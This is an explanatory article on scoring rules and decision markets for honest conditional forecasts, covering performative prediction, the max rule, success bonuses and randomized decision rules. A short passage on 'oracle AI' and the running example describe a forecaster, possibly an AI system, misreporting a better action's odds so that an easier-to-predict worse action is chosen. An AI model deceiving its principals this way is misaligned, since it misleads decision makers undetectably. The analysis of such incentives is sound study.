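# Eliciting honest forecasts for every available action when the forecasts decide which action is taken

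## Scoring rules, conditional forecasts and decisions that follow them

Someone choosing between several actions will often ask other people what each action would lead to. A health ministry asks epidemiologists how many infections to expect with and without distancing rules. A company asks its analysts how a product would sell at two different prices. The decision maker is whoever asks and then acts, and the forecaster is the person, trader or AI system that answers. The forecaster provides a conditional forecast, which gives, for each available action, the probability of each outcome if the decision maker takes that action.

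The decision maker then takes one action and sees its outcome, but never learns what the rejected actions would have brought. The forecaster can therefore earn a reward only on the forecast for the chosen action, even though the choice depended on all the forecasts. Since about 2010, economists and computer scientists have formally studied whether any payment scheme can make it best for the forecaster to be honest about every action. The answer depends a good deal on what the decision maker is willing to give up.

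Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. The forecaster knows these probabilities, but the decision maker, who wants the action to succeed, does not. A decision rule is a procedure that uses the reported forecasts to choose an action. The obvious one is the max rule, which always chooses the action with the highest reported probability of success. If the forecaster reports honestly, the max rule chooses A.

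### Paying for accuracy

The simplest case is a single question with no decision attached, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. A scoring rule is a formula that scores the forecaster based on the reported probability and the outcome. The best-known one, the Brier score, comes from meteorology. Brier (1950) introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, after more than half a century of controversy over grading weather forecasts. In the form where higher is better, the score is minus the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. A report of 0.7 scores −0.09 if it rains and −0.49 if it stays dry.

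Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p and reports r. The expected score is

−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero when r = p and negative otherwise, so the forecaster does best by reporting exactly what it believes. The second term measures how uncertain the question is. It doesn't contain r, so the forecaster can't change it as long as the report has no effect on the weather.

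The logarithmic score also makes honesty the unique best report. It pays the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so the expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive below r = p and negative above it, so the expected score is highest at r = p. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers train large language models on this quantity with the sign flipped, under the name of cross-entropy loss.

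A scoring rule is proper if an honest report maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) set out this standard definition in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. In 1956, McCarthy had already characterised the proper rules for questions with finitely many outcomes, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces how researchers developed them during the 1970s into a general method for assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

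An honest forecaster's expected Brier score is −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 for action A, where p = 0.5, and −0.1875 for action B, where p = 0.25. The forecaster therefore expects to score 0.0625 higher on a question about B than on one about A, even though B is the worse action. The expected score is higher when the outcome is more predictable, and it reaches its maximum of zero when either failure (p = 0) or success (p = 1) is certain. The logarithmic score also favors B, with expected scores of about −0.69 for A and −0.56 for B.

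No strictly proper scoring rule can give every honest forecast the same expected score. Gneiting and Raftery's characterisation shows why. An honest forecaster's expected score is a curve G(p) over all the probabilities p that it might believe. A forecaster that reports r is choosing the straight line that touches the curve at r, and its expected score is the height of that line at p, its actual belief. Honesty is strictly best when every such line lies below the curve except at the point of contact, which means that the curve has to bend upwards everywhere (it is strictly convex). Such a curve cannot be flat, so an honest forecaster always expects a higher score on some questions than on others, and the designer of the rule can only choose which ones.

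None of this matters when someone else picks the questions. A weather forecaster paid by the Brier score would rather work in a desert than on a changeable coast, because desert weather is easier to predict. But a forecaster assigned to the coast still gets the best expected score by reporting honest probabilities for the weather there.

### When the forecast moves the outcome

All this assumes, as McCarthy stated, that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote this assumption and then drop it in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Many real forecasts violate it. A warning of heavy traffic sends drivers down other roads, and a grim economic outlook changes what investors do. Machine-learning researchers call a forecast that influences its own outcome a performative prediction.

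Honesty becomes harder to define here, because the right number moves when the forecaster announces one. Write q(r) for the probability of the event once the forecaster has announced r. The announcement is accurate if q(r) = r, and an r with this property is a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

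q(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

Announcing a 0.3 probability of a run leads to an actual probability of about 0.25, so the forecast is wrong. Announcing 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 makes the actual probability equal the announced one, so each of these is a self-fulfilling prediction. Accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to prefer 0.1, which leaves the bank fairly safe, to 0.9, which makes a run very likely.

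The Brier score gives the forecaster a reason to prefer some announcements over others. Announcing 0.6 has an expected score of −0.24, while 0.1 and 0.9 each have one of −0.09. Announcing that a run is certain has the best expected score, −0.054, even though that forecast is inaccurate, since it raises the chance of a run to 0.946 rather than 1.

A forecaster can gain by misreporting near any fixed point other than 0.5, provided the forecast influences the event there. Moving the report away from the fixed point by a small amount ε brings a penalty for inaccuracy that grows with ε squared. The same move shifts the probability of the event in proportion to ε, and a shift towards 0 or 1 makes the event easier to predict. For small enough ε, the gain from easier prediction exceeds the penalty.

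Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a possible world in which that probability is the only fixed point (the only report that matches the probability it brings about), yet some other report scores higher. This holds even in worlds where a change in the report moves the outcome's probability by less than the change itself. If the world's reaction is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, then with probability one no report short of certainty is both a fixed point and the best-scoring report. They also bound the size of the error by a quantity that shrinks as the forecast's influence shrinks. For questions with two outcomes and a known cap on that influence, they construct a rule that pushes the error below any tolerance, but only by making accuracy exponentially more important in one part of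 the probability scale than in another. They doubt that anyone could use such a rule in practice, and they show that no proper rule can achieve this for questions with more than two outcomes. In their simulations with five outcomes and a score equivalent to Brier's, the best-scoring report lay an average Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it brought about. These were toy models with linear reactions, so the figure is at best a first guess, but it is too large to ignore.

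### Fixing the action

A self-defeating prediction, one that makes itself false, can be even worse for the forecaster because there may be no fixed point, meaning no forecast that is still correct once announced. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half. There will be few infections with distancing and many without it. If the forecaster announces 0.8, the policy makers act, and the correct probability was 0. If the forecaster announces 0.3, they do nothing, and the correct probability was 1, so no forecast from 0 to 1 is correct.

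Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point whenever the reaction to the forecast is continuous. Here the reaction jumps at one half, which leaves the forecaster with no true forecast to report. Decision makers who use a fixed threshold to choose between acting and not acting will routinely produce such jumps.

Policy makers can avoid this problem by asking for a probability under each action. The forecaster reports the probability of many infections with distancing and without it, and the policy makers take whichever action has the lower probability. Here the forecaster reports 0 with distancing and 1 without, so the policy makers impose distancing and infections stay low, as forecast. The forecast without distancing was also correct, since there would have been many infections, but nobody can ever check it because that action wasn't taken.

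The repair works because the forecast affects infections only through the policy makers' decision, so once that decision is fixed, the forecast can't change the outcome. Boeken and colleagues call this condition forecast-invariance, meaning that for each action, the outcome probabilities are the same whatever the forecaster reports. When it holds, there is exactly one correct conditional forecast, and announcing it doesn't change it. They also prove something close to a converse. If all one knows is a diagram of which variables affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the diagram leaves no connection between forecast and outcome once the action is given.

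This condition is demanding. It fails if the forecast frightens people into staying at home without an order, because the forecast then affects infections other than through the official rules. It can also fail through a hidden common cause. Suppose ministers hold private hospital figures, and they impose distancing after any alarming forecast but after a mild one only if the figures are bad. Distancing would then go together with worse outcomes when it follows a mild forecast, so the probability of many infections given distancing would depend on what the forecaster announced. One can sometimes restore the condition by holding more things fixed, for instance by forecasting infections for each combination of official rules and voluntary behaviour. Boeken and colleagues concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. Still, most of the work on paying for conditional forecasts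 assumes it, and it seems a reasonable approximation for a confidential forecast to a single decision maker.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already publishes conditional forecasts of this sort, giving expected temperatures for several scenarios of future air pollution. A group of epidemiologists forecasting Covid-19 in Germany and Poland instead kept to unconditional forecasts, with horizons so short that new public health measures would hardly have time to affect the results. Such forecasts are useful for anticipating next week's case numbers, but a government can't use them to decide whether to impose the measures.

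### Where the question came from

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional forecasts to guide decisions well before this account of why they make sense. In *Policy Markets*, a short essay of April 1996, he suggested getting the forecasts from betting. In his example, people would bet on whether the United States would go to war, with all bets called off if President Clinton lost his bid for re-election. The market odds would then estimate the probability of war given a Clinton victory. A second market, with bets called off if Clinton won, would do the same for his defeat. Voters could compare the two prices to see whether his re-election made war more or less likely. Hanson argued that pundits on such questions have agendas and lose nothing by being wrong, whereas anyone who thinks a market price is mistaken can expect to make money by correcting it.

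He also showed how to avoid the paperwork of cancelled bets by using two assets. One pays a dollar if Clinton wins and there is war, and the other pays a dollar if Clinton wins and there is no war, so the pair pays a dollar if Clinton wins. If the first trades at 6 cents and the pair at 60 cents, the implied probability of war given a Clinton victory is 10%.

The Iowa Electronic Markets ran a similar market that same year, letting people trade on the vote share each party would receive, conditional on which candidate became the Republican nominee. In *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, Berg and Rietz (2003) later used those prices to show how a party might consult a market when choosing a candidate. When a decision maker acts on such prices, the arrangement is called a decision market.

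The same problem arises with AI systems that only answer questions. Some researchers have proposed building an "oracle AI", which makes forecasts and pursues no goals of its own, as a safer way to use very capable systems. Oesterheld and colleagues consider proper scoring rules as a possible objective for such a system. People would presumably consult an oracle about what to do, so its forecasts would determine which action they took, and only the forecasts for that action could be scored.

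Othman and Sandholm formalized the problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), the source of the example with actions A and B. They modeled the decision rule explicitly, alongside the scoring rule, and asked whether the two together still reward honest forecasts. Hanson's scheme refunds bets on the policy not taken, so a forecaster can misreport that policy's prospects without penalty, and may gain if the misreport causes its rejection.

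## Why one forecaster is held to honesty only about the chosen action

Suppose the forecaster earns the Brier score on whichever action the decision maker takes. Under the max rule, honest reports of 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B lead the decision maker to take A, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for A and keeps the honest 0.25 for B, the decision maker takes B, and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.1875. The decision maker's chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and nobody can detect the lie because A is never tried.

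The forecaster could also get B taken by overstating B's chances, but its outcome would then count against that forecast. The table compares the three reports.

| Report for A | Report for B | Action taken | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | −0.25 | −0.693 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | −0.1875 | −0.562 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | B | −0.255 | −0.703 |

Overstating B leaves the forecaster slightly worse off than honesty does, but understating A carries no penalty. Any forecast for A below 0.25 works as well as 0.2.

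A good track record doesn't protect against this trick. If the forecaster uses it in a hundred similar decisions, B succeeds in about 25 of them, as forecast, so a decision maker who compares past forecasts with outcomes will conclude that the forecaster is excellent.

Both scores are higher on average when the outcome is more predictable, so the forecaster may prefer the worst action. If two actions had success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.05, honesty would give an expected Brier score of −0.21, while understating the better action's chances so that the other was chosen would give −0.0475. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the better action is also the more predictable one, and lying doesn't improve the expected score. In general, lying improves it only if the action chosen as a result has a success probability below 0.5, so the decision maker has no reason to suspect the chosen action's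 forecast when it is above 0.5. This is little help when every action is unlikely to succeed.

The decision maker can be a group of people. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who finds traffic jams on one road hard to predict. The forecaster announces a terrible jam there, which sends all the drivers down another road, where traffic is easier to forecast.

### A missing reward and a reward for lying

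In the running example, nothing rewards the forecaster for being honest about the action that the decision maker rejects, and the Brier score rewards a lie about it. These are separate problems, because a payment scheme can remove the reward for lying and still leave the forecaster with no reason to tell the truth.

Under the max rule, no payment based on the chosen action's outcome is strictly proper. Imagine two forecasters who agree that A succeeds with probability 0.5. One believes that B's probability is 0.25, and the other believes it is 0.1. If both report honestly, the decision maker takes A either way. Because the forecasters agree about A, they also agree on how much each of these reports would earn on average. If one report earned more, the forecaster with the other belief would do better by copying it. A proper scheme must therefore pay both reports the same on average, so either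 forecaster can report the other's number for B and expect the same payment.

For the same reason, a proper scoring rule can depend on the forecasts for rejected actions only through the action they lead to. Othman and Sandholm showed this, and Boeken and colleagues extended it to any decision maker who takes the action with the highest expected utility according to the forecasts. Suppose a decision maker worries that forecasters understate actions' chances of success, and fines them for any forecast below 0.2 on a rejected action. If A is chosen, a forecaster who believes that B has a 0.1 chance will report 0.2 for it. The fine therefore makes an otherwise honest forecaster overstate B's chance, because the outcome of A can't show whether a low forecast for B was honest.

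Some random decision rules have the same problem. Chen and Kash (2011) proved in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* that no strictly proper scoring rule exists if a decision rule sometimes excludes an action and the forecaster can then change the forecast for that action without changing the probabilities of taking the others. They left open whether one exists when a decision rule excludes actions but the forecaster can't do this.

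The reward for lying is easier to remove. A scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper with a decision rule if no lie raises the expected score and any lie about an action the decision maker might take lowers it. The forecaster can still lie about a rejected action without lowering the expected score, as long as the decision maker still rejects it.

This definition is a corrected version of Othman and Sandholm's, which mishandled ties. Suppose that both actions succeed with probability 0.5 and the forecaster reports 0.4 for the first. The decision maker takes the second, whose forecast is accurate, so the forecaster is not penalized for the lie. As Chen and Kash point out, the original definition overlooked this case, and Othman and Sandholm's own scoring rule did not satisfy it. The corrected version requires a strict penalty only when the lie concerns an action that the report could lead to.

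The remedies differ in which failures they address. Taking every action with some probability can both remove the forecaster's reward for lying and give it a reason to be honest about rejected actions, but the decision maker must then sometimes take an action that looks bad. Paying the forecaster according to the decision maker's utility removes only the reward for lying. Zero-sum scores, which make several forecasters compete, also target that reward.

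### Scores that treat success and failure alike

A scoring rule is symmetric if it treats the two outcomes alike, so that reporting 0.7 for an action that succeeds earns the same score as reporting 0.3 for one that fails. The Brier and logarithmic scores are symmetric. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper with the max rule.

The reason is the shape of G(p), an honest forecaster's expected score at probability p. If the score is strictly proper, G bends upwards everywhere. If the score is also symmetric, G has the same value at p and 1 − p, so it is lowest at 0.5 and rises on either side. But the max rule is safe only if G rises all the way from 0 to 1. If G falls anywhere, a forecaster can face two actions where the worse one gives the higher expected score, and can get the worse one taken by understating the probability of the better one. A has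 a probability of exactly 0.5, so it is the action that a forecaster scored by any symmetric, strictly proper rule would least want taken.

A forecaster who has to serve the decision maker's goals needs pay that depends on whether the decision maker wants success or failure, and a symmetric score pays the same in both cases. Symmetry is a sensible default when nobody acts on a forecast, since a weather service has no reason to pay more when it rains than when it stays dry.

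The Brier score suits a decision maker who wants the most predictable action and doesn't care whether it succeeds. Chen and Kash mention a "strange" decision rule that takes the action whose probability of success is farthest from 0.5, and they show how to construct a quasi-strictly proper score for it. Working through their construction gives the Brier score plus a constant.

### Adding a bonus for success

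An asymmetric score can remove the reward for lying. Othman and Sandholm's version looks only at the report r for the chosen action, and pays 2r − r² if the action succeeds and −r² if it fails. Since 2r − r² equals 1 − (1 − r)², this is simply the Brier score with one point added for success. If the chosen action's true probability is p, the forecaster expects

p(2r − r²) − (1 − p)r² = p² − (r − p)².

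Reporting r for the chosen action when its true probability of success is p lowers the expected score by (r − p)², as under the Brier score. But under this rule an honest forecast has an expected score of p², which increases with the probability of success. No report can have an expected score above the square of the best action's probability, and honest forecasts reach that maximum. In the running example, honest forecasts lead to A and an expected score of 0.25, while understating A's probability so that B is chosen gives 0.0625.

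Any bonus above 0.25 is enough in the running example, but a bonus that works for every pair of actions has to be at least one point. With half a point, for instance, a forecaster would still prefer an action with a 0.1 chance of success to one with a 0.25 chance, since the expected scores are −0.04 and −0.0625. No fixed bonus works for every pair under the logarithmic score. Its curve falls so steeply near zero that, however large the bonus, the forecaster would still prefer the worse action in some pairs where both are very unlikely to succeed.

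Chen and Kash generalised this approach. For two outcomes, the designer picks any strictly convex curve whose values put the actions in the same order as the decision maker's ranking, and derives the payments from its tangents. The curve p² gives Othman and Sandholm's score, and a curve that decreases as p rises from 0 to 1 suits a decision maker who wants the event not to happen.

For decisions with more than two outcomes, they suggest paying 2Uu − U², where u is the utility of the actual outcome and U is the expected utility according to the forecast for the chosen action. They describe this rule as quasi-strictly proper, but that can't be right with three or more outcomes, because the forecast affects the payment only through U. Suppose the outcomes are worth 0, ½ and 1. A forecast that the outcome worth ½ is certain and a forecast of an even chance of 0 or 1 both give U = ½, so a forecaster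 who believes one can report the other without lowering their expected payment. The rule still leads the decision maker to the best action as long as no utility is negative, but it doesn't guarantee an honest distribution even for the action taken.

Even with two outcomes, the bonus doesn't give the decision maker a reliable number for B, because the forecaster can report anything below 0.5 for it and expect the same score. The decision maker learns that B isn't better than A, which is enough to choose between them. But if A then becomes unavailable, the decision maker has no trustworthy forecast for B.

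### When the decision rule is not fixed in advance

The bonus works because the decision maker follows the max rule and the forecaster knows this. Boeken and colleagues asked whether a single scoring rule could work for every decision rule. They kept the assumption of forecast-invariance, so a correct conditional forecast always exists. They considered ordinary scores, which depend only on the forecast for the chosen action and on its outcome, and proved that no such score meeting one mild condition is proper for all decision rules. For each such score, there is a decision rule under which the forecaster gains by lying even about the chosen action.

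The condition is that a slightly wrong forecast for an action that is easy to forecast can have a higher expected score than an honest forecast for one that is hard to forecast. The Brier score meets this condition in the running example. The expected score is −0.25 for an honest forecast for A, −0.1875 for an honest forecast of 0.25 for B, and −0.19 for a false forecast of 0.3 for B. If the decision maker takes B only when the forecaster reports exactly 0.3 for it, and otherwise takes A, the forecaster expects a higher score from falsely reporting 0.3 (−0.19) than from being honest (−0.25). The logarithmic score and the Brier score with the success bonus also meet the condition.

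Nobody would use such a decision rule on purpose, so the proof alone is little evidence of how often the problem arises. But Boeken and colleagues also give an example with thresholds, which real organisations use. The decision maker takes B if the forecast for A is at most 0.4 and the forecast for B is at least 0.4, and takes A otherwise. The forecaster's best strategy is to report 0.4 for both. The decision maker then takes B, and the expected Brier score is −0.21, compared with −0.25 for honest forecasts. Both forecasts are wrong, this time including the one for the action taken.

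Making the decision partly random doesn't by itself make honesty optimal. The theorem covers both fully deterministic decision rules and rules that give every action a positive probability. For example, if the decision maker picks A or B by a coin toss a third of the time and follows the threshold rule otherwise, honesty has an expected score of about −0.24, lower than the roughly −0.22 from reporting 0.4 for both actions. Random choice can restore honesty only if the score also depends on each action's probability of being chosen.

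The success bonus is consistent with the theorem because it is designed for one known decision rule. In practice, the decision maker should commit to a rule before asking for forecasts and then stick to it. Suppose a committee promises to follow the max rule and pays the Brier score with the bonus, but everyone knows that it dismisses any forecast above 0.45 as hype. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.5 for A, the committee takes B and the forecaster's expected payment is 0.0625. Reporting 0.45 instead gets A taken and raises the expected payment to 0.2475, so the committee's scepticism gives the forecaster a reason to misreport, which the payment scheme was supposed to prevent.

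### Traders who improve on a standing estimate

Many decision markets would pay traders differently, using a mechanism that Hanson devised for ordinary prediction markets. The market displays a current estimate, which any trader can replace with a new one. When the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of their new estimate minus the score of the one it replaced. Each trader in effect pays off the previous one, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the final and first estimates, however many people trade.

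In an ordinary prediction market this preserves the incentives of the underlying score, because the trader can't affect the score of the old estimate. In a decision market, the trader can affect it by changing which action the decision maker takes. Suppose the market's estimates are 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, and the last trader before the close knows that the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25. If the trader only corrects B to 0.25, the decision maker takes A, and the trader earns nothing because the estimate for A hasn't changed. If the trader also lowers A to 0.2, the decision maker takes B. The false forecast for A is then never scored, and the trader expects to earn (0.25 − 0.1)² = 0.0225 for improving the forecast for B.

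The success bonus can't prevent this. Both the new estimate and the old one earn the bonus if B succeeds, so it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. More generally, any strictly proper score pays the trader for correcting the estimate for B only if the decision maker takes B. Othman and Sandholm found that every scoring rule leaves room for manipulation in a market that uses the max rule, and proposed choosing one that keeps the incentive to manipulate small.

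*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The market puts the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because they did not change the wind forecast. If the trader reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the trader earns an expected 2/9. The paper's scoring rule doubles differences in the Brier score, so this is equivalent to a Brier gain of 1/9. The trader believes that solar is worse than the market forecast, but can profit from that belief only if the company chooses solar anyway.

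Lying can be profitable even when an expert can improve only slightly on the market's forecast. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who uses a market to choose between two developers. The market gives the first a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and the second an 80% chance. An expert believes the first developer's chance is really 70% and agrees with the market about the second. The expert can make money by pretending that the second developer is incompetent, so that the manager hires the first. The expected gain from this lie is only 0.01 under the Brier score, but an honest report would earn nothing.

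In Othman and Sandholm's market example, the trader overstates the worse action instead of understating the better one. The market's forecasts for the two actions are 0.8 and 0.3, and the trader believes the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.75. The trader raises the second forecast to 0.81, just enough to get that action taken. Chen and Kash give the expected gain as about 0.15, but the score they state gives 0.45² − 0.06², which is about 0.20. Either figure is more than honesty earns, which is again zero. This manipulation would fail in the running example, because the trader would have to raise B from 0.1 to above 0.5, which is further from the true 0.25 than 0.1 is.

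The two manipulations also differ in what happens if someone trades afterwards. If a manipulator pushes A from 0.5 down to 0.2, the next trader can profit by restoring it to 0.5. A is then taken, and that trader expects to earn 0.3² = 0.09, while the manipulator expects to lose the same amount. This lie is therefore risky for anyone who isn't sure of trading last. Raising the second action to 0.81 is much safer. The manipulator hasn't changed the first action's estimate, so they lose nothing if the decision maker ends up taking that action. A later trader with the same beliefs would earn nothing by lowering the second action to its true 0.75, because the decision maker would then take the first action, whose estimate was already right. The market can therefore keep favoring the worse action even though all its traders know it is worse.

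Chen and Kash suggest some ways a market might avoid this problem. A trader whose beliefs differ slightly, say 0.79 and 0.74, will have a reason to change at least one of the numbers. Traders who are confident that the market will reach the right answer whatever they report have no reason to lie, because they don't expect to influence the choice. But the decision maker can't arrange either condition, and people trading just before the close have good reason to think they can influence the choice.

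The sponsor can instead pay a trader the full score of the new estimate, without subtracting the previous estimate's score. Honesty is then optimal again if the score includes the success bonus and the trader expects to trade last. This is expensive because the sponsor pays for each estimate in full instead of only for the market's overall improvement. Chen and Kash therefore propose making the offer to one randomly selected trader every hour or every day, which limits the cost but leaves the other traders' incentives unchanged.

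A market that strictly rewards honesty about every action needs a different decision rule. Chen and colleagues proved that a suitable score exists if and only if the decision rule has full support, meaning that it gives every action a probability above zero whatever the final estimate is. Their score divides each payment for the action taken by the probability the rule gave that action.

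## Taking every action with some probability

Chen and colleagues explain their answer to the decision maker's problem by comparing it to marking exams. A teaching assistant has time to mark only one question on each midterm. If the students can guess which question that will be, they will study for it and neglect the rest. The assistant should therefore give every question some chance of being marked, and scale up the marks on questions that were unlikely to be chosen. Each student's expected grade is then the same as if the assistant had marked the whole exam, so students have no reason to neglect any question.

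A forecaster has a reason to get an action's forecast right only if the decision maker might take that action. On this view, the decision maker should choose by lottery and give every action some chance, including the ones that look bad.

### How the probabilities cancel

After seeing the forecasts, the decision maker takes action a with probability φ_a. These probabilities add up to 1, and none of them is zero. Write r_a for the forecast for action a, and s(r_a, o) for its ordinary score when the outcome is o, using the Brier score or any other strictly proper rule. If the lottery picks a, the forecaster receives s(r_a, o) divided by φ_a. A forecaster who believes that o follows a with probability p_a(o) therefore expects

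Σ_a φ_a Σ_o p_a(o) s(r_a, o)/φ_a = Σ_a Σ_o p_a(o) s(r_a, o).

The right-hand side is a sum of ordinary expected scores, one for each action, as if the decision maker could take every action and see every outcome. Each term is highest when the forecast for that action is honest, and a lie about one action doesn't affect the other terms. The lottery's probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them.

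In the running example, suppose the decision maker takes the better-looking action 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Without the division, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.9 × (−0.25) + 0.1 × (−0.1875), or about −0.244. If the forecaster reports 0.2 for A, B becomes the better-looking action. A forecast of 0.2 for an action that succeeds half the time has an expected Brier score of −0.34, so the forecaster expects 0.9 × (−0.1875) + 0.1 × (−0.34), or about −0.203. The forecaster still does better by lying, because the decision maker too rarely takes the action with the false forecast. The decision maker would have to take the worse-looking action about 38% of the time before the forecaster did best by being honest.

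With the division, an honest forecast has an expected score of −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.4375, and the lie has an expected score of −0.34 − 0.1875 = −0.5275. The difference of 0.09 is (0.5 − 0.2)², the usual Brier penalty for misreporting A. It would be the same whether the decision maker took the worse-looking action 1% or 40% of the time.

### The price of the lottery

The decision maker now succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.475 instead of 0.5, which is an average loss of one success in every forty decisions. This loss is small compared with the damage a lying forecaster can do under the max rule, where a lie can lower the chance of success to 0.25. But the division also makes the payments vary much more. The table shows what an honest forecaster can receive.

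| Result | Probability | Brier score | Score after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is taken and succeeds or fails | 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.278 |
| B is taken and fails | 0.075 | −0.0625 | −0.625 |
| B is taken and succeeds | 0.025 | −0.5625 | −5.625 |

Whenever the lottery picks B, the payment is multiplied by ten. If the decision maker took B only 1% of the time, the chance of success would rise to 0.4975, but the worst score would be −56.25.

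All of this assumes that the forecaster is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average payment. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when the possible reward is fairly small, but dividing by a small probability makes rewards and losses large. A forecaster that dislikes big losses will move its forecast for B towards one half, where success and failure bring the same score, and multiplying the payment by ten gives it more reason to do so.

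The designer has some control over who bears the risk. In the two-outcome case, another scheme that fits Chen and colleagues' general formula pays 2r_a/φ_a if the chosen action succeeds and nothing if it fails, and then deducts the sum of the squares of all the forecasts. The forecaster expects

Σ_a p_a² − Σ_a (r_a − p_a)²,

where p_a is now the true probability that action a succeeds. Honesty is again strictly best for every action. In the running example, an honest forecaster can lose at most 0.3125, while the decision maker has to pay about 4.69 if the lottery picks B and B succeeds. The forecaster's large loss has become a large bill for the decision maker.

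Whether the lottery is worth using depends on what the forecasts are for. Under the Brier score with the success bonus, a single forecaster already leads the decision maker to A every time and gives an honest forecast for A. The lottery adds an honest forecast for B, which is useful if A may become unavailable or if the decision maker wants to know how much better A is. Someone who only wants to pick the right action once has little reason to use it. The lottery also works for a decision maker who can't say in advance which outcomes are good, because its score doesn't depend on the decision maker's goals.

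### Why no action can be left out

The argument that ruled out strict properness for the max rule applies whenever even one action is excluded, however many others the lottery includes. It also applies in a market, because a trader's own estimate can differ from the final one. If some final estimate would lead the decision maker to exclude B, a trader who expects that estimate has no reason to be honest about B. Full support is therefore necessary in a market, as Chen and colleagues proved. It is also sufficient, because the division turns any strictly proper score into one that works with any full-support rule.

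There is a small exception when there is only one forecaster, because the forecaster's own report then determines which actions the rule excludes. Chen and Kash propose a rule that takes each action with a probability proportional to its forecast chance of success. In the running example, it takes A with probability two thirds and B with probability one third. This rule excludes an action only if its forecast is exactly zero. Under the second scheme above, an action with a forecast of zero would bring no payment even if it succeeded, so leaving it untested doesn't affect the payment. A forecaster who believes that B has a 0.25 chance of success but reports zero still loses 0.0625, because the expected payment on A is lower.

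Chen and colleagues showed that whenever a strictly proper scheme for one forecaster excludes an action, an arbitrarily small change in the forecasts can give every action some chance of being taken. They doubt that such exclusions have any practical use. The proportional rule is also an unattractive way to avoid bad actions, since its chance of success in the running example is only about 0.417.

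### Successive traders

Chen and Kash found that choosing the action at random isn't enough to ensure honest forecasts in a market that pays traders for improving on the current estimate, even when the score is strictly proper for a single forecaster. They paired the proportional rule with the score just described. Suppose the market already shows the correct forecasts, 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. The last trader should leave them unchanged, but does best by replacing both with their average, 0.375, for an expected gain of about 0.031. The trader has to pay the old estimate's score, which is higher when the chosen action succeeds, so the trader gains by making the decision maker less likely to take the better action. If another trader with the same beliefs followed, they would leave both forecasts at 0.375, and the decision maker couldn't use them to choose between the actions.

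Chen and Kash asked whether any random rule could give traders good incentives, and Chen and colleagues answered in their paper on decision markets. The scheme that failed scored the old estimate with the probabilities implied by that estimate. The remedy is to wait until the market closes, set the lottery's probabilities from the final estimate, and divide each payment by the probability of the action taken. A trader's expected payment is then the sum of the improvements they made to each action's forecast, whatever the final estimate is.

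The manipulations that worked under the max rule now lose money or earn less than honest forecasts. In the market that shows 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, the last trader knows that the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25. Correcting B earns the trader an expected 0.0225, whether or not B is the more likely choice. Also lowering A to 0.2 would lose the trader an expected 0.09. In the market that shows 0.8 and 0.3 when the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.75, raising the second forecast to 0.81 earns an expected profit of about 0.199, but correcting it to 0.75 earns 0.2025. If someone raises it to 0.81 anyway, the next trader can earn an expected 0.0036 by correcting it, so the market no longer gets stuck on the worse action.

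This guarantee covers traders who consider only what the current trade will earn. A trader who plans to trade twice may post a false estimate, let others follow it, and then profit from correcting them. Ordinary prediction markets have the same weakness, and the lottery does not fix it.

Chen and colleagues proved that every strictly proper decision market with a smooth scoring formula corresponds to a set of prediction markets in which each trade has the same expected payoff as in the decision market. A risk-neutral trader would therefore be indifferent between the decision market and a world where the decision maker took every action and settled a separate market on each.

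Some results about prediction markets therefore carry over, including results on when prices come to reflect everything the traders know. Chen and colleagues note that these results apply directly if a trader's information about one action is independent of what happens under the others, but they leave the other cases open. Those cases are likely to be common. News about electricity prices, for example, would be relevant to both solar and wind energy.

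### Rarer bad actions and larger losses

A sponsor would like to approximate the max rule by making bad actions very rare. This doesn't raise the sponsor's expected payments to traders, because the probabilities cancel there just as they do in the traders' expected earnings. But Chen and colleagues showed that if a rule lets the probability of some action come arbitrarily close to zero, the sponsor's worst-case loss has no upper limit.

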